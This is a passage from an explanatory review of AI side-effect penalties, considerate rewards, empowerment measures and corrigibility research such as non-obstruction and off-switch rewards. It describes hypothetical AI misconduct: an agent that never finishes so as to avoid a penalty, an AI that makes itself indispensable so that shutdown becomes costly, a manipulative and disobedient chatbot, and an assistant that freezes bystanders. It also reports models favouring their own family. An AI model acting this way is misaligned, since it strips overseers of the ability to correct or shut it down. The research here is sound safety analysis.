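A designer may want some agents to count for more than others. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also give a version in which each agent has its own coefficient. The term at the end becomes

γ × (α₁E₁(s′) + α₂E₂(s′) + … + αₙEₙ(s′))

where E₁(s′) is the expected return of agent 1, averaged over its possible value functions, and so on. Agent 1 is the acting agent, so this version includes a self-regarding term as well.

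In the common room, if Ana and Ben each have a coefficient of 1, the robot turns the heating up high when Chloe's coefficient is below 2 and leaves it alone when hers is above 2. It never prefers the slight increase, although that is the best choice for the worst-off student. Alamdari and colleagues give another version for helping the worst-off, which uses only the lowest weighted return.

The coefficients also have to correct for differences in scale. If we counted Chloe's output in paragraphs instead of pages, at five to a page, her numbers would be five times as large and the robot would leave the heating alone, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents' rewards may have very different scales and that it may be hard to find coefficients that make them comparable.

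A big enough gain on the agent's own task can outweigh harm to other agents, however large their coefficients are. If a side effect reduces the next agent's return by 10 and that return has a coefficient of 2, an acting agent with α₁ = 1 will accept the side effect for any gain above 20 (ignoring discounting). Balogh shows that a large enough fixed penalty can be enough when the agent's own values are bounded, but that a fixed penalty fails when those values can grow without limit. Balogh uses a veto instead. A learned measure scores how acceptable each action is for the people it affects, from 0 to 1, and the agent may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5. If no action does, it must take one with the highest score. In Balogh's small simulated worlds, networks with this protection did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. A veto requires the designer to decide in advance which harms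 are unacceptable, whereas a coefficient lets the agent weigh a small harm against a large benefit.

Language models can behave as if they weighted agents differently, even without an explicit coefficient. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven situations involving another AI agent. In one, a model had filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs, and a second agent could run nothing unless the model gave up some of its places. Across the situations, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration on average, and it showed more when helping required it to give up less. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also more considerate towards models of their own family. Cassel and colleagues measured only behaviour and warn that considerate behaviour need not come from concern for the other agent.

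### Counting skills instead of returns

A designer may know what other people can do without knowing how much they gain from it. For such cases, Alamdari and colleagues replace the value functions with skills, which the technical literature calls options. A skill consists of a policy, a rule for when to stop, and a set of states in which it can start. Frying an egg, for example, can start only if there is an egg and a clean pan. The auxiliary reward uses only the starting states:

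F(s′) = the total probability of the skills that can start in s′

If others are equally likely to attempt any of four skills, and two of them require the pan that the robot has left dirty, F is 0.5. Washing the pan raises F to 1. If that takes three steps at a reward of −1 each, the robot washes the pan if α₂ exceeds 6 (with α₁ = 1 and no discounting). Alamdari and colleagues describe α₂ as a budget, the amount of negative reward the agent will accept so that someone can use a skill. If the list contains only skills that people could use when the agent began, the term rewards the agent for preserving those abilities.

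Being able to start a skill doesn't guarantee a good result, so a further version multiplies each probability by the return that the skill would bring. This version has a flaw when those returns are negative, as they are when every step gives a reward of −1. A skill then lowers F only if it can start, so the agent would do better by making it impossible to start.

Designers can also discourage a skill by giving it a negative weight. Alamdari and colleagues imagine a deer that can eat the plants in a vegetable garden. If this skill has a negative weight, the agent might build a fence to stop the deer. They warn that someone could use the weights in the same way to reduce people's wellbeing or agency.

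### An incentive never to finish

Adding other agents' returns to the acting agent's reward when it finishes can give it a reason not to finish. When each step gives a reward of −1, the value of a state to the next agent is minus the number of steps that agent will need. The acting agent receives this negative value when it finishes, even if it has done no damage.

For instance, suppose a robot is one step from finishing, the next student will need 25 steps to cook, both caring coefficients are 1, and γ is 0.9. If the robot finishes, its return is −1 + 0.9 × (−25) = −23.5. If it walks in circles forever, its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, which sums to −10. The robot therefore keeps walking, and the student, who can't start until the robot stops, never gets to cook.

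Alamdari and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that this cannot happen with the expected-return variant under three conditions:

1. There is no discounting, so γ = 1.
2. The acting agent's own reward is negative at every step before the end.
3. At least one policy is certain to reach a terminal state eventually, wherever the agent starts.

Every optimal policy then finishes with probability 1. A policy with some chance of never finishing has an expected return of minus infinity, because the agent may be penalized for infinitely many steps. It can't be optimal, because a policy that is certain to finish has a finite return, however badly the next agent does. In the example, finishing now has a return of −26, and walking in circles has a return of minus infinity. The proof also requires α₁ to be above 0, because otherwise the steps don't lower the agent's return.

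Alamdari and colleagues' experiments use no discounting and set α₁ to 1, and the agents in the kitchen and Craft-World tests lose reward at every step. Many ordinary tasks don't meet the conditions. The robot in the room with the vase earned 1 for reaching the far side and 0 on every earlier move, so the second condition fails. If the next person's expected return is −25, the robot gets −24 for crossing the room and 0 for standing still, so it does better to stand still. A designer could add a small penalty per step, but would also have to give up discounting.

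### Craft-World: how much weight to give others

Alamdari and colleagues tested how the size of the coefficient affects behaviour in Craft-World, a grid inspired by the game Minecraft. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box before it can leave. To do so, an agent fetches wood and a hammer and takes them to a factory, which it can enter only with a key. There is one key, and an agent can put it down in only two places. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can't make its box.

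Besides returning the key, the first agent can carry extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory, so that the second agent only needs to get the key and go straight there. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1, and leaving extra wood at the factory reduces the first agent's reward by another 12.

The second agent learned its policy in advance and then kept to it. Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent 700 times, raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01 while α₁ stayed at 1. The behaviour changed as follows:

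- With α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second fails.
- With α₂ above 0, the first agent returns the key on its way out. This costs it little or nothing and helps the second agent a great deal.
- At higher values, it makes larger sacrifices, such as carrying the extra materials and leaving the key near the door where the second agent will enter. The second agent gains only a little from this, and the average return of the two falls.

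The fall follows from the reward formula, so it could have been predicted without the experiment. With both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the first agent maximises the sum of the two returns. With a higher α₂, it also accepts losses larger than the other agent's gains. If carrying the extra wood reduced the first agent's return by 12 and saved the second agent four steps, the first agent would carry it once α₂ was above 3, and the two together would lose 8. The researchers' choice of 12 therefore helps determine the value of α₂ at which the fall begins. For a designer, the more useful result is that a small coefficient already prevented the worst side effect.

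The first agent also knew the second agent's value function with certainty, which a real robot would not. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed some of this information in games where all the agents learn at once. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used what it had learned to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do. In two of the three games, the best of these agents did as well as agents that could see the others' actual rewards. But in the main experiments all the agents had the same reward function, so each could learn about the others from its own experience.

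Mohamed and colleagues also found that the most productive arrangements often left one agent with almost nothing. In their games, somebody has to pull a lever so that others can leave a room, or clean a river so that apples grow for everyone. An average like the one in Craft-World can't show that one agent did so badly.

### Blocked goals in symbolic planning

Klassen and colleagues developed a version of the idea for symbolic planning, an older branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A state is a list of facts, such as "the door is open". Each action requires certain facts and adds or removes others, and the goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Because this kind of planning doesn't need rewards, the method can count what other agents can still achieve instead of estimating their returns.

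They distinguish three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is any change to a fact that the goal did not ask for. (A fluent is a fact that can change.)
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's existing way of reaching a goal no longer works, even if a different way remains. Avoiding these saves others the trouble of making a new plan.

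In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Taking the direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean as many as three squares, and if it chooses them well, it blocks only one goal. The raccoon can then still reach the fountain, but not by the path it had planned.

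To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it. The truck first reaches its goal. The planner then saves the state and lets each animal try for each of its goals, restoring the saved state after every attempt. Each goal that an animal fails to reach adds a penalty, so the plan with the lowest total penalty contains the route that blocks the fewest goals. The designer can give some goals larger penalties than others, for example based on how probable they are.

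The researchers compared these plans with ordinary ones and with plans that change as few facts as possible. The table gives three of their twelve test problems. Floortile is about robots painting a floor, and Storage is about moving crates.

| Problem | Facts changed, ordinary plan | Facts changed, least-change plan | Goals blocked, ordinary plan | Goals blocked, least-change plan | Goals blocked, goal-preserving plan |
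|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17 | 13 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Floortile, first problem | 6 | 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Storage, third problem | 14 | 10 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Changing fewer facts helped the other agents in Storage, made no difference to them in Wildlife, and blocked a goal in Floortile that the ordinary plan had left achievable. This is good evidence that the amount a plan changes is a poor measure of how it affects other agents. However, the problems are small, and in seven of the twelve the ordinary plan blocked no goals.

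The planner took between 14 and 97 seconds to find goal-preserving plans, compared with half a second or less for ordinary ones. Preparing the rewritten problem also took longer when the researchers added objects irrelevant to the task. With two extra copies of every object in the third Storage problem, it took about 49 seconds instead of 0.9.

The method counts a goal as preserved even if it now takes ten times as long to reach. Klassen and colleagues suggest adding a measure of quality, which would bring the method closer to counting returns. The method also considers only what others can do immediately afterwards. If a robot leaves enough milk for one more dish, it has blocked none of the next cook's goals, but the cook after that may have no milk.

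Planning programs have seldom had to deal with side effects because people usually write a program's list of facts by hand for one task, and that list often can't express that a vase is broken. Klassen and colleagues expect this to change if programs learn their descriptions of the world from data, since the learned descriptions would probably include many more effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) likewise argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for future planners.

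### People with differing values

In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues presented their reward as a possible route to pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems fit the diversity of human values. In their view, an agent can be well aligned in this sense without adopting other people's preferences or following social norms. It should pursue its own goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the whole group, and it should preserve others' ability to act when their welfare depends on reaching their own goals. A robot chef may well wash the dishes, as the norm requires, but it does so to help the next cook achieve their goals.

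The formulas are the same as in 2022, except that coefficients can now be assigned to groups as well as individuals. Alamdari and colleagues add two ideas for combining people's returns. One is the generalised Gini welfare function, which gives more weight to those who do worse. In the common room, weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the lowest, middle and highest return give totals of 27 for leaving the heating unchanged, 31 for a slight increase and 33 for a large one. With weights of 5, 2 and 1, the totals are 35, 41 and 37, so the robot turns the heating up only slightly. Equal weights would lead to the same choice as the expected return, and putting all the weight on the lowest return would lead to the same choice as the worst-case rule.

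The other idea is to let the group vote. Ana and Ben would outvote Chloe, and the heating would go up high. A vote that uses only each person's order of preference avoids comparing pages with paragraphs, but it doesn't account for how much Chloe loses.

The 2024 paper contains no new experiments, and Alamdari and colleagues say it does not resolve how to define pluralistic alignment for AI agents. Ana, Ben and Chloe may disagree about how to combine their returns as much as about the heating, and the designer still has to choose a rule.

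## Proposals between the two: considering others without knowing their goals

To use an other-regarding term, a designer has to list value functions for the people it covers. A robot that cleans hotel rooms will affect guests about whom the designer knows nothing, so the designer has little to list. A self-regarding term avoids this difficulty by leaving the guests out. Some researchers have tried to include such people anyway, by using the acting agent's values in place of theirs, by protecting them whatever their goals may be, or by protecting their influence over what happens next.

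### Empathic Q-learning

A robot that has learned to avoid falling down stairs has learned something about what stairs could do to a cat. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, turn this thought into an algorithm. It estimates another agent's prospects by calculating what the learner could expect in the same position, with the learner's own rewards. After each move, the program takes four steps:

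1. It updates the learner's ordinary Q-values from the reward the learner received.
2. It constructs an imaginary state in which the learner and the other agent have swapped places.
3. It takes the learner's highest Q-value in the swapped state as an estimate of how well the other agent can expect to do.
4. It averages this estimate with the learner's own prospects and trains a second set of Q-values to predict the average.

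The learner chooses its actions by the second set. If *r* is the reward for the move, s′ the new state and s″ the swapped one, the average is

σ × (r + γ × max Q(s′)) + (1 − σ) × γ × max Q(s″)

Here max Q is the highest Q-value in a state, and σ is a selfishness weight between 0 and 1. With σ = 1 the learner is an ordinary Q-learner, and with σ = 0 it pursues only its estimate of the other agent's reward.

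Suppose a robot can drive straight through a room or go around a cat. Going straight is worth 10 to the robot but leaves the cat in a position that the robot would value at 2. Going around is worth 9 to the robot and leaves the cat in a position that the robot would value at 9. (All four values are discounted.) With σ = 0.5, the average is 6 for going straight and 9 for going around. The robot goes straight only if σ is above 0.875.

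Bussmann and colleagues tested the algorithm in two small grids. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 for every step it stays in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, their positions just before determine which one is harmed. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat leaves the room. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which made survival easier because the cat was the only danger. Robots with a lower σ learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average, but they eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat.

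In the second grid, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery collected is worth 1, the second 0.9, and so on. If the robot takes all nine, the total reward is 5.4, whereas a split of five and four gives 7.4. Robots with a lower σ left more batteries for the human, and the rewards were most equal at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, the robot collected fewer batteries than the human.

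Both tests suit the method because a collision can put either the robot or the cat out of action, and the human values batteries exactly as the robot does. The cat and the human also moved at random, so neither showed any preference that could conflict with the robot's estimate. Bussmann and colleagues hand-coded the swapping of places, and their code used the cat's position even when the robot could not see the cat.

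When the two agents want different things, the estimate can include a benefit the other agent wouldn't get or overlook a harm to it. Bussmann and colleagues mention a robot that earns reward by plugging itself into a wall, which does nothing for a cat. An empathic robot might give up its place at the socket so that the cat could have it. Overlooking a harm is more dangerous. The robot chef in the student kitchen has no allergies, so nothing in its experience would make cross-contamination look bad from a student's position.

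Bussmann and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. The learner could extend only its negative rewards to others, and so avoid doing to them what it would not want done to itself. Other agents could also signal when they suffer a large loss, so that the learner finds out where its estimate fails.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) tries to remove the assumption of shared values. It gives the analogy of a person who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice, but can understand someone else's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining chocolate instead. In the paper's method, a neural network changes the other agent's situation just enough that the learner's best action there matches what the other agent actually did. Suppose the learner collects green pellets and the other agent moves left towards a red one. The network swaps the colours, so that the learner would also move left. The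 learner's Q-value for moving left in the altered scene then estimates what the move was worth to the other agent.

This allows for different and even opposite tastes, but the learner now has to watch the other agent act, and the two agents' preferences must have a similar structure. The method also assumes how strongly the other agent cares. Someone who slightly prefers red pellets and someone who badly needs them would both move left, and the learner would value both moves as much as its own moves towards green pellets. Senadeera and colleagues count this common scale as an advantage because the learner can add the two agents' values without converting them. But the scale comes from the learner, and the other agent's behaviour does not confirm it.

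The reward estimates of Mohamed and colleagues also start from the learner's own rewards, so they have the same limit. If the two agents have different reward functions, the estimate is the reward the learner would have received in the other agent's place.

Even when the reward functions are the same, the learner can judge only what it has experienced. In the river-cleaning game, an agent that only cleans may stop encountering apples, and its model may then no longer estimate their value accurately. Mohamed and colleagues therefore retrain the model on stored moments that brought a reward. They also found that an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off if the learner considers only past rewards, so one version adds an estimate of future rewards.

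### Non-obstruction: no worse off for any goal

In 2020, Turner proposed a condition that leaves the person's goal open and protects every candidate. Let S be a set of goals that a person might have. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if, for every goal P in S,

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

V_P(on) is the value the person can expect for goal P if they switch the AI on and then act as though P were their goal. V_P(off) is the same value if the AI stays off.

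Only the person knows their goal, so the AI must follow the same policy whatever the goal is, while the person can act on it. An AI that steers towards one fixed outcome will therefore fail for most goals, while one that leaves the person in control can succeed for many.

Take the student common room again, with one resident who may work better in a warm room or a cool one. Suppose the thermostat is jammed. Without the robot, the resident writes 4 pages if they like warmth and 7 if they like it cool. If the robot turns the heating up slightly but leaves the thermostat jammed, the figures become 5 and 6, so it has obstructed the second goal. If it repairs the thermostat, the resident can choose the best setting for either goal, and the figures become 9 and 7. The robot then passes without knowing which goal the resident has, because neither figure is lower than it would have been without the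 robot.

Turner used the condition to explain why people want AI to be corrigible, meaning that they can correct it and it does not manipulate them. In Turner's view, people value correction because it protects them if the designers have misjudged the goal. An AI that accepts every correction may still fail the condition, because it may do damage before anyone has time to correct it. An AI may also meet the condition even though nobody can correct it, if it leaves people better off for every goal they are likely to have.

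One critic objected that the condition forbids too much. It rules out a change that reduces the value of one goal by 1 and adds 10 for every other goal, but allows a change that adds 1 for one goal and nothing for the rest. The critic was most concerned that it would stop an AI from sharing useful information. Suppose people can't yet tell whether their true goal is P or Q, and are following a plan that is excellent for Q but only 40% as good for P. The AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Telling people about it would slightly reduce what they achieve if their goal turns out to be Q, so a non-obstructive AI can't tell them.

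The critic also doubted that the world without the AI is a sensible standard. Without the AI, people might mistakenly commit the world to a narrow goal in a way that is hard to reverse. Preventing this would make anyone who really had that goal worse off, so the AI would have to protect that commitment.

Turner replied that non-obstruction was meant to help understand what people want from corrigibility, not to be a rule for an AI to follow. Turner also expected people's prospects without the AI to be less lopsided than the critic feared. The two agreed that the strict inequality has this problem and that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. For example, if the AI had to preserve at least 98% of what people could achieve without it for each goal, the plan that is 99% as good for Q would pass. The critic saw no general way to work out how large the margin has to be.

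Another disagreement concerned how competently people pursue their goals. If the calculation assumes that people plan perfectly, an AI can pass by leaving them in a position where a perfect planner would do well but a real person would make disastrous mistakes. Turner's definition uses the way people actually act, including their mistakes. That answers the objection in principle, but it requires predicting how people would behave if they had goals they don't have. Turner conceded that nobody can predict this fully.

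Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove a result about non-obstruction in a simpler setting, where a person can ask the AI to shut down. For every change in what the person wants, and in how they behave as a result, the person must do at least as well as if the AI had shut down. Carey and Everitt consider all changes that leave the person as watchful as before. They prove that an AI is non-obstructive under all of these exactly when it meets two requirements:

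- It shuts down whenever the person asks.
- It ensures that the person asks whenever letting it continue would be worse than shutdown. Deceiving the person or withholding information could violate this.

Acting on a correct guess about the person's interests is not enough. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and disobeys instructions, but correctly judges when the user would be better off without it and shuts down then. It serves that user well, but it still obstructs a user who simply wants it to obey.

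An AI can meet both requirements and still trap people by making itself indispensable. If an AI that runs an electricity network has dismantled every other way of running it, shutting the AI down causes a blackout. The person then has good reason not to ask for shutdown, and the AI still meets both requirements. This loophole exists because the AI's earlier actions can make shutdown worse, whereas Turner's original comparison is with a world in which the AI never ran, which the AI cannot make worse. Carey and Everitt close the loophole by adding a third requirement, caution, which says that shutdown must never leave the person below a neutral level of wellbeing. Checking this requires knowledge of the person's values, which non-obstruction was supposed to make unnecessary.

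### Empowerment as a measure of another agent's influence

Empowerment measures, without reference to any goals, how much an agent's actions determine its future states. It is the mutual information between the actions and the states, which is the number of bits someone would learn about where the agent ends up by finding out which actions it took.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. Suppose the rooms and the corridor outside have four squares each, and an agent can reach any square that isn't cut off by a locked door. If an agent's actions determine which square it ends up on, and each reachable square is equally likely, the agent without the key has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. The agent with the key can reach eight squares, so it has 3 bits. The calculation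 uses randomly chosen actions, so the key counts even if its owner would never use it.

Empowerment can also fall even when every place remains reachable. Suppose a person chooses between two rooms and always ends up in the one they chose, so their empowerment is 1 bit. Now an assistant overrides half of the choices and sends the person to a random room. The person still ends up in the chosen room 75% of the time, but their empowerment drops to 0.19 bits. A measure of only whether each room is reachable would not change. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer empowerment to reachability.

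Earlier researchers trained assistants to raise one person's empowerment, or the number of states open to that person, so that the assistant could help without inferring what the person wanted. Yang and colleagues study what such an assistant does to a third party. Let J_B be the bystander's empowerment, added up over an episode with discounting. They define bystander disempowerment as

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

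The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above 0. In the experiments, the reference assistant chooses its actions at random.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a generator of five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, to measure how often this happens. A user and a bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, earn a reward of 1 for reaching it and then receive a new goal. The assistant learns to help the user and gets no reward for anything that happens to the bystander. The assistant comes in four versions, which differ in how it can move boxes and whether it can freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each version and trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered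 the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant has the most power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the largest gap arises because an assistant that infers the user's goal may treat the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The assistant that calculates the user's empowerment has less to gain from freezing anyone, because that calculation already assumes the bystander moves at random.

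In the highest-scoring layouts, the assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another used boxes to build a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box that blocked the way out because the user never needed that corner.

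The trapped bystander was no worse off than at the start, but the case counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moves boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. Some of the percentages may therefore reflect failures to help, and a comparison with an assistant that does nothing could produce different figures. The sample of layouts is also biased, because the generator places boxes next to the user to give the assistant something to do. The experiment is better evidence that the assistant's objective matters than it is for any estimate of the share of real assistants that would harm bystanders.

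Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 further layouts, in which the user and the bystander need a key to enter their goals. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less. The sum gives both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no obvious right answer about whom to favour. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need information about what actions each of them can take.

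A more basic problem with empowerment is that people often reduce their own options on purpose. The forum post *Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read* proposes an agent that weighs its own utility against the number of futures another agent can still reach. In its toy example, two agents share a battery. The first moves and then shuts down, and each step it takes leaves the second with less charge and fewer places to go. With an intermediate weight, the first agent gives up a small part of its gain and leaves the second some charge.

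A commenter pointed out that a person might want to glue a vase in place to stop it falling. Gluing it rules out every future in which the vase is moved or broken, so an agent that protects the number of possible futures may try to remove the glue. The post acknowledges that having more possible futures is not the same as being able to reach better ones.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also object that empowerment has no clear connection to achieving goals. They propose a measure of a person's power that covers a wide range of possible goals without any attempt to guess the actual one. For each goal, the program estimates the probability C that the person will reach it, discounted for delay. The person's power is

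log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Someone who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has 1 bit of power, while someone with an even chance at each of four goals has 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities reduces the weight of uncertain goals. Heitzig and Potham require an exponent above 1 to favour reliable options over uncertain ones, and they suggest 2. Their group total gives extra weight to the people with the least power.

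C is close to the quantity that Krakovna and colleagues compute for the acting agent, but it is computed for a person and depends on how that person would actually behave. If someone has a key but doesn't know which door it opens, the key adds to their empowerment when the calculation assumes perfect choices, but adds little to C. As with non-obstruction, the designer therefore needs a model of what people would do if they had each goal. The glued vase also remains a problem, because gluing it puts some goals permanently out of reach and lowers the person's measured power.

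Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from axioms and work through stylised situations, but leave tests of the approach to a companion paper. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they offer the "cautious assessment" that such an objective might be safer than giving an AI a utility function to maximise directly.

### An impact penalty with a separate term for the off switch

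If measuring everything a person can do is too hard, a designer could protect the person's ability to stop the AI, which matters more than most abilities, and use a penalty on the AI's impact to cover the rest. Carey and Everitt suggest attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward as ways to make shutdown safe without precise knowledge of a person's values.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), combines the two in one reward. It has five terms, in order of priority:

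1. deference, which rewards the AI for waiting for a person's approval before it acts;
2. switch access, which penalizes any change in the probability that the off switch works;
3. truthfulness;
4. low impact, based on attainable utility preservation;
5. the task itself.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a violation of the terms above it. Suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and has a weight of 1, so the AI's choices can change it by at most 2. If the smallest possible penalty for impact is 0.5, a weight above 4 on the impact term makes even that penalty larger than anything the AI could gain on the task. In attainable utility preservation with a single weight λ, by contrast, a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty.

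The switch-access term considers others in a narrow sense, because it concerns what a person can do. The low-impact term is less purely about the agent itself than in the original method, because Nayebi compares scores for the state that the action leads to rather than the agent's own prospects. These scores can include the chance that someone will be able to switch the AI off.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, an AI that maximises this reward always waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. For several rounds, Nayebi derives an upper limit on the probability of a violation when the AI has learned the terms imperfectly. The paper has no experiments, and Nayebi says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

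Nayebi also shows that an obedient AI can satisfy all the single-round requirements and still leave people worse off on average, for instance if they approve harmful actions. To guarantee a benefit in a single round, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches the AI off whenever its action would do more harm than shutdown, and that shutdown is harmless on average. The guarantee for several rounds requires the lowest expected task utility in any safe round to be at least as high as the upper limit on task utility, which few real tasks could meet.

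A robot chef whose switch works perfectly can still use up the milk. Doing so doesn't change the switch-access term, so the next cook has to rely on the impact penalty, or on an overseer who notices in time and cares whether there is milk left for porridge.

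## When preserving one's own options protects others

A term that counts only the robot chef's own future options can also protect the next cook. If the robot might later have to make porridge itself, using up the milk would reduce its own future reward, so the cook may still find some. The cook may also be fine without milk if the robot is still around, takes requests and can make the porridge some other way.

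In the first case, other people need the same things as the robot and can do the same things with them. In the second, the robot stays available and lets people correct it. Krakovna and colleagues mainly mean the second case, since the future tasks they consider are ones people may give the agent. But on AXRP, Krakovna said side effects matter because "you might want to do things in the environment" later, which could equally describe a person acting alone.

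Preserving an agent's own options protects others only in some circumstances, so a designer who relies on a self-regarding term has to check that they hold. Balogh proved that a learner is indifferent to others if it learns only from its own reward. The proof also applies to a learner with a self-regarding term, unless the designer used information about other people to choose the tasks or their weights.

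### When others need what the agent needs

We can make the first case exact by comparing two formulas. As before, A(s′) is the weighted sum of the acting agent's own value functions in s′, the state a move leads to. B(s′) is the same sum for other agents, and r₁ is the reward for the current task.

| | Reward for a move before the end | Reward for the last move |
|---|---|---|
| Future-task reward | r₁ + β(1 − γ)A(s′) | r₁ + βA(s′) |
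| Considerate reward | α₁r₁ | α₁r₁ + γα₂B(s′) |

Alamdari and colleagues show that the future-task reward is a special case of their considerate reward. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Remove discounting by setting γ to 1. The factor 1 − γ becomes 0, so the future-task reward adds nothing before the last move. The factor γ in the considerate reward becomes 1.
2. Set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to β.
3. Fill the list of value functions in B with the acting agent's own, and give each one the probability of its future task. If several tasks have the same value function, add up their probabilities. B is now equal to A, and the two rewards are identical.

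The same steps work for the decrease-only form, which compares each value with its value in the starting state. This form matches Krakovna and colleagues' version with a reference state if the environment is deterministic and the reference state is the starting state. They use the state that the baseline policy would have reached as the reference state. In a kitchen where nothing changes unless the robot acts, doing nothing leaves the kitchen in its starting state, so the two reference states are the same.

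The third step is algebra, but applying it to a real person requires the factual claim that the person's value functions match the robot's. This means that the person wants the same outcomes, can take the same actions, starts from the same place and has access to the same objects. The person also has to act optimally, because Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent takes the best route to each goal.

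The match doesn't have to be perfect. If a student takes five steps longer than the robot whatever the state of the kitchen, the student's return is lower by the same amount after every ending, so the best ending stays the same. If every kind of damage lowers the student's return by twice as much as it would lower the robot's, doubling β corrects for the difference.

Discounting is a bigger obstacle. Krakovna and colleagues define γ as strictly below 1 and used 0.99 and 0.95 in their experiments, so the identity doesn't exactly describe the agents they trained. With discounting, the future-task reward also counts losses that the agent reverses before it finishes. Suppose a robot needs three moves for its task, γ is 0.9, and β and α₂ are both 1. Until the last move, a stool blocks the sink and lowers the value of the future task from 1 to 0.9. The future-task reward then adds 0.981 in total,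 compared with 1 if the stool had never been there. The considerate reward adds 0.729 in both cases because it counts only the state at the end.

Without discounting, a robot could break a vase and receive no penalty if it could mend it later, because delay would no longer reduce the value of a goal. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by penalizing the agents for every step.

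### The kitchen comparison

Alamdari and colleagues compared the two kinds of term in a simulated kitchen. The acting agent collects ingredients from the fridge or the shelves and prepares a meal, and then the next agent does its own task. Every action costs 1. They trained the acting agent with three different rewards:

- the task reward alone;
- the considerate reward, with both caring coefficients at 1;
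- a version of the future-task reward, which uses the same formula as the considerate reward but calculates how well the acting agent itself could do the next agent's task.

They measured each agent's step difference, which is the number of steps it took minus the number it would have needed if it had started from the original kitchen and ignored everyone else. A positive difference is the effort the acting agent made for the next one, or the inconvenience that remains for the next agent. The next agent's difference is infinite if it can't do its task at all.

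In the Salad scenario, the two agents have the same abilities. The acting agent takes its ingredients from the fridge, and if it leaves the door open, everything else inside spoils. With the task reward alone, it left the door open, and the next agent could not make its meal. With either of the other rewards, it took one extra step to close the door, and the next agent had a step difference of 0.

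This agreement follows from the identity. If the next agent needs ten steps to make its meal, the acting agent would also need ten, so both calculations give the same value to a closed fridge. The two rewards also led to the same behaviour in Cookies, where the acting agent starts preheating the oven for the next one, but to different behaviour in Peanut, where the next agent has an allergy, and in Salt, where it is shorter.

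Alamdari and colleagues gave the future-task version in this comparison an advantage over the original by telling it which task the next agent would do, instead of using random goals. Salad shows that an agent can use its own abilities as a stand-in for another agent's once it knows what that agent wants to do, but it doesn't test whether random goals would have been enough. The comparison also leaves out the reference state, but this makes no difference in Salad, where closing the door only prevents a loss.

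### When people can correct the agent

On AXRP, Turner told Filan that convenience is not the only reason to measure the robot's abilities. If a person can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how far the person's prospects can fall, because the person can always have the robot do what they need.

When a robot keeps the only screwdriver in the house, the owner can no longer tighten a loose door handle, but the robot can do it on request. The owner is worse off only if the robot refuses, is busy or has taken the screwdriver to another house.

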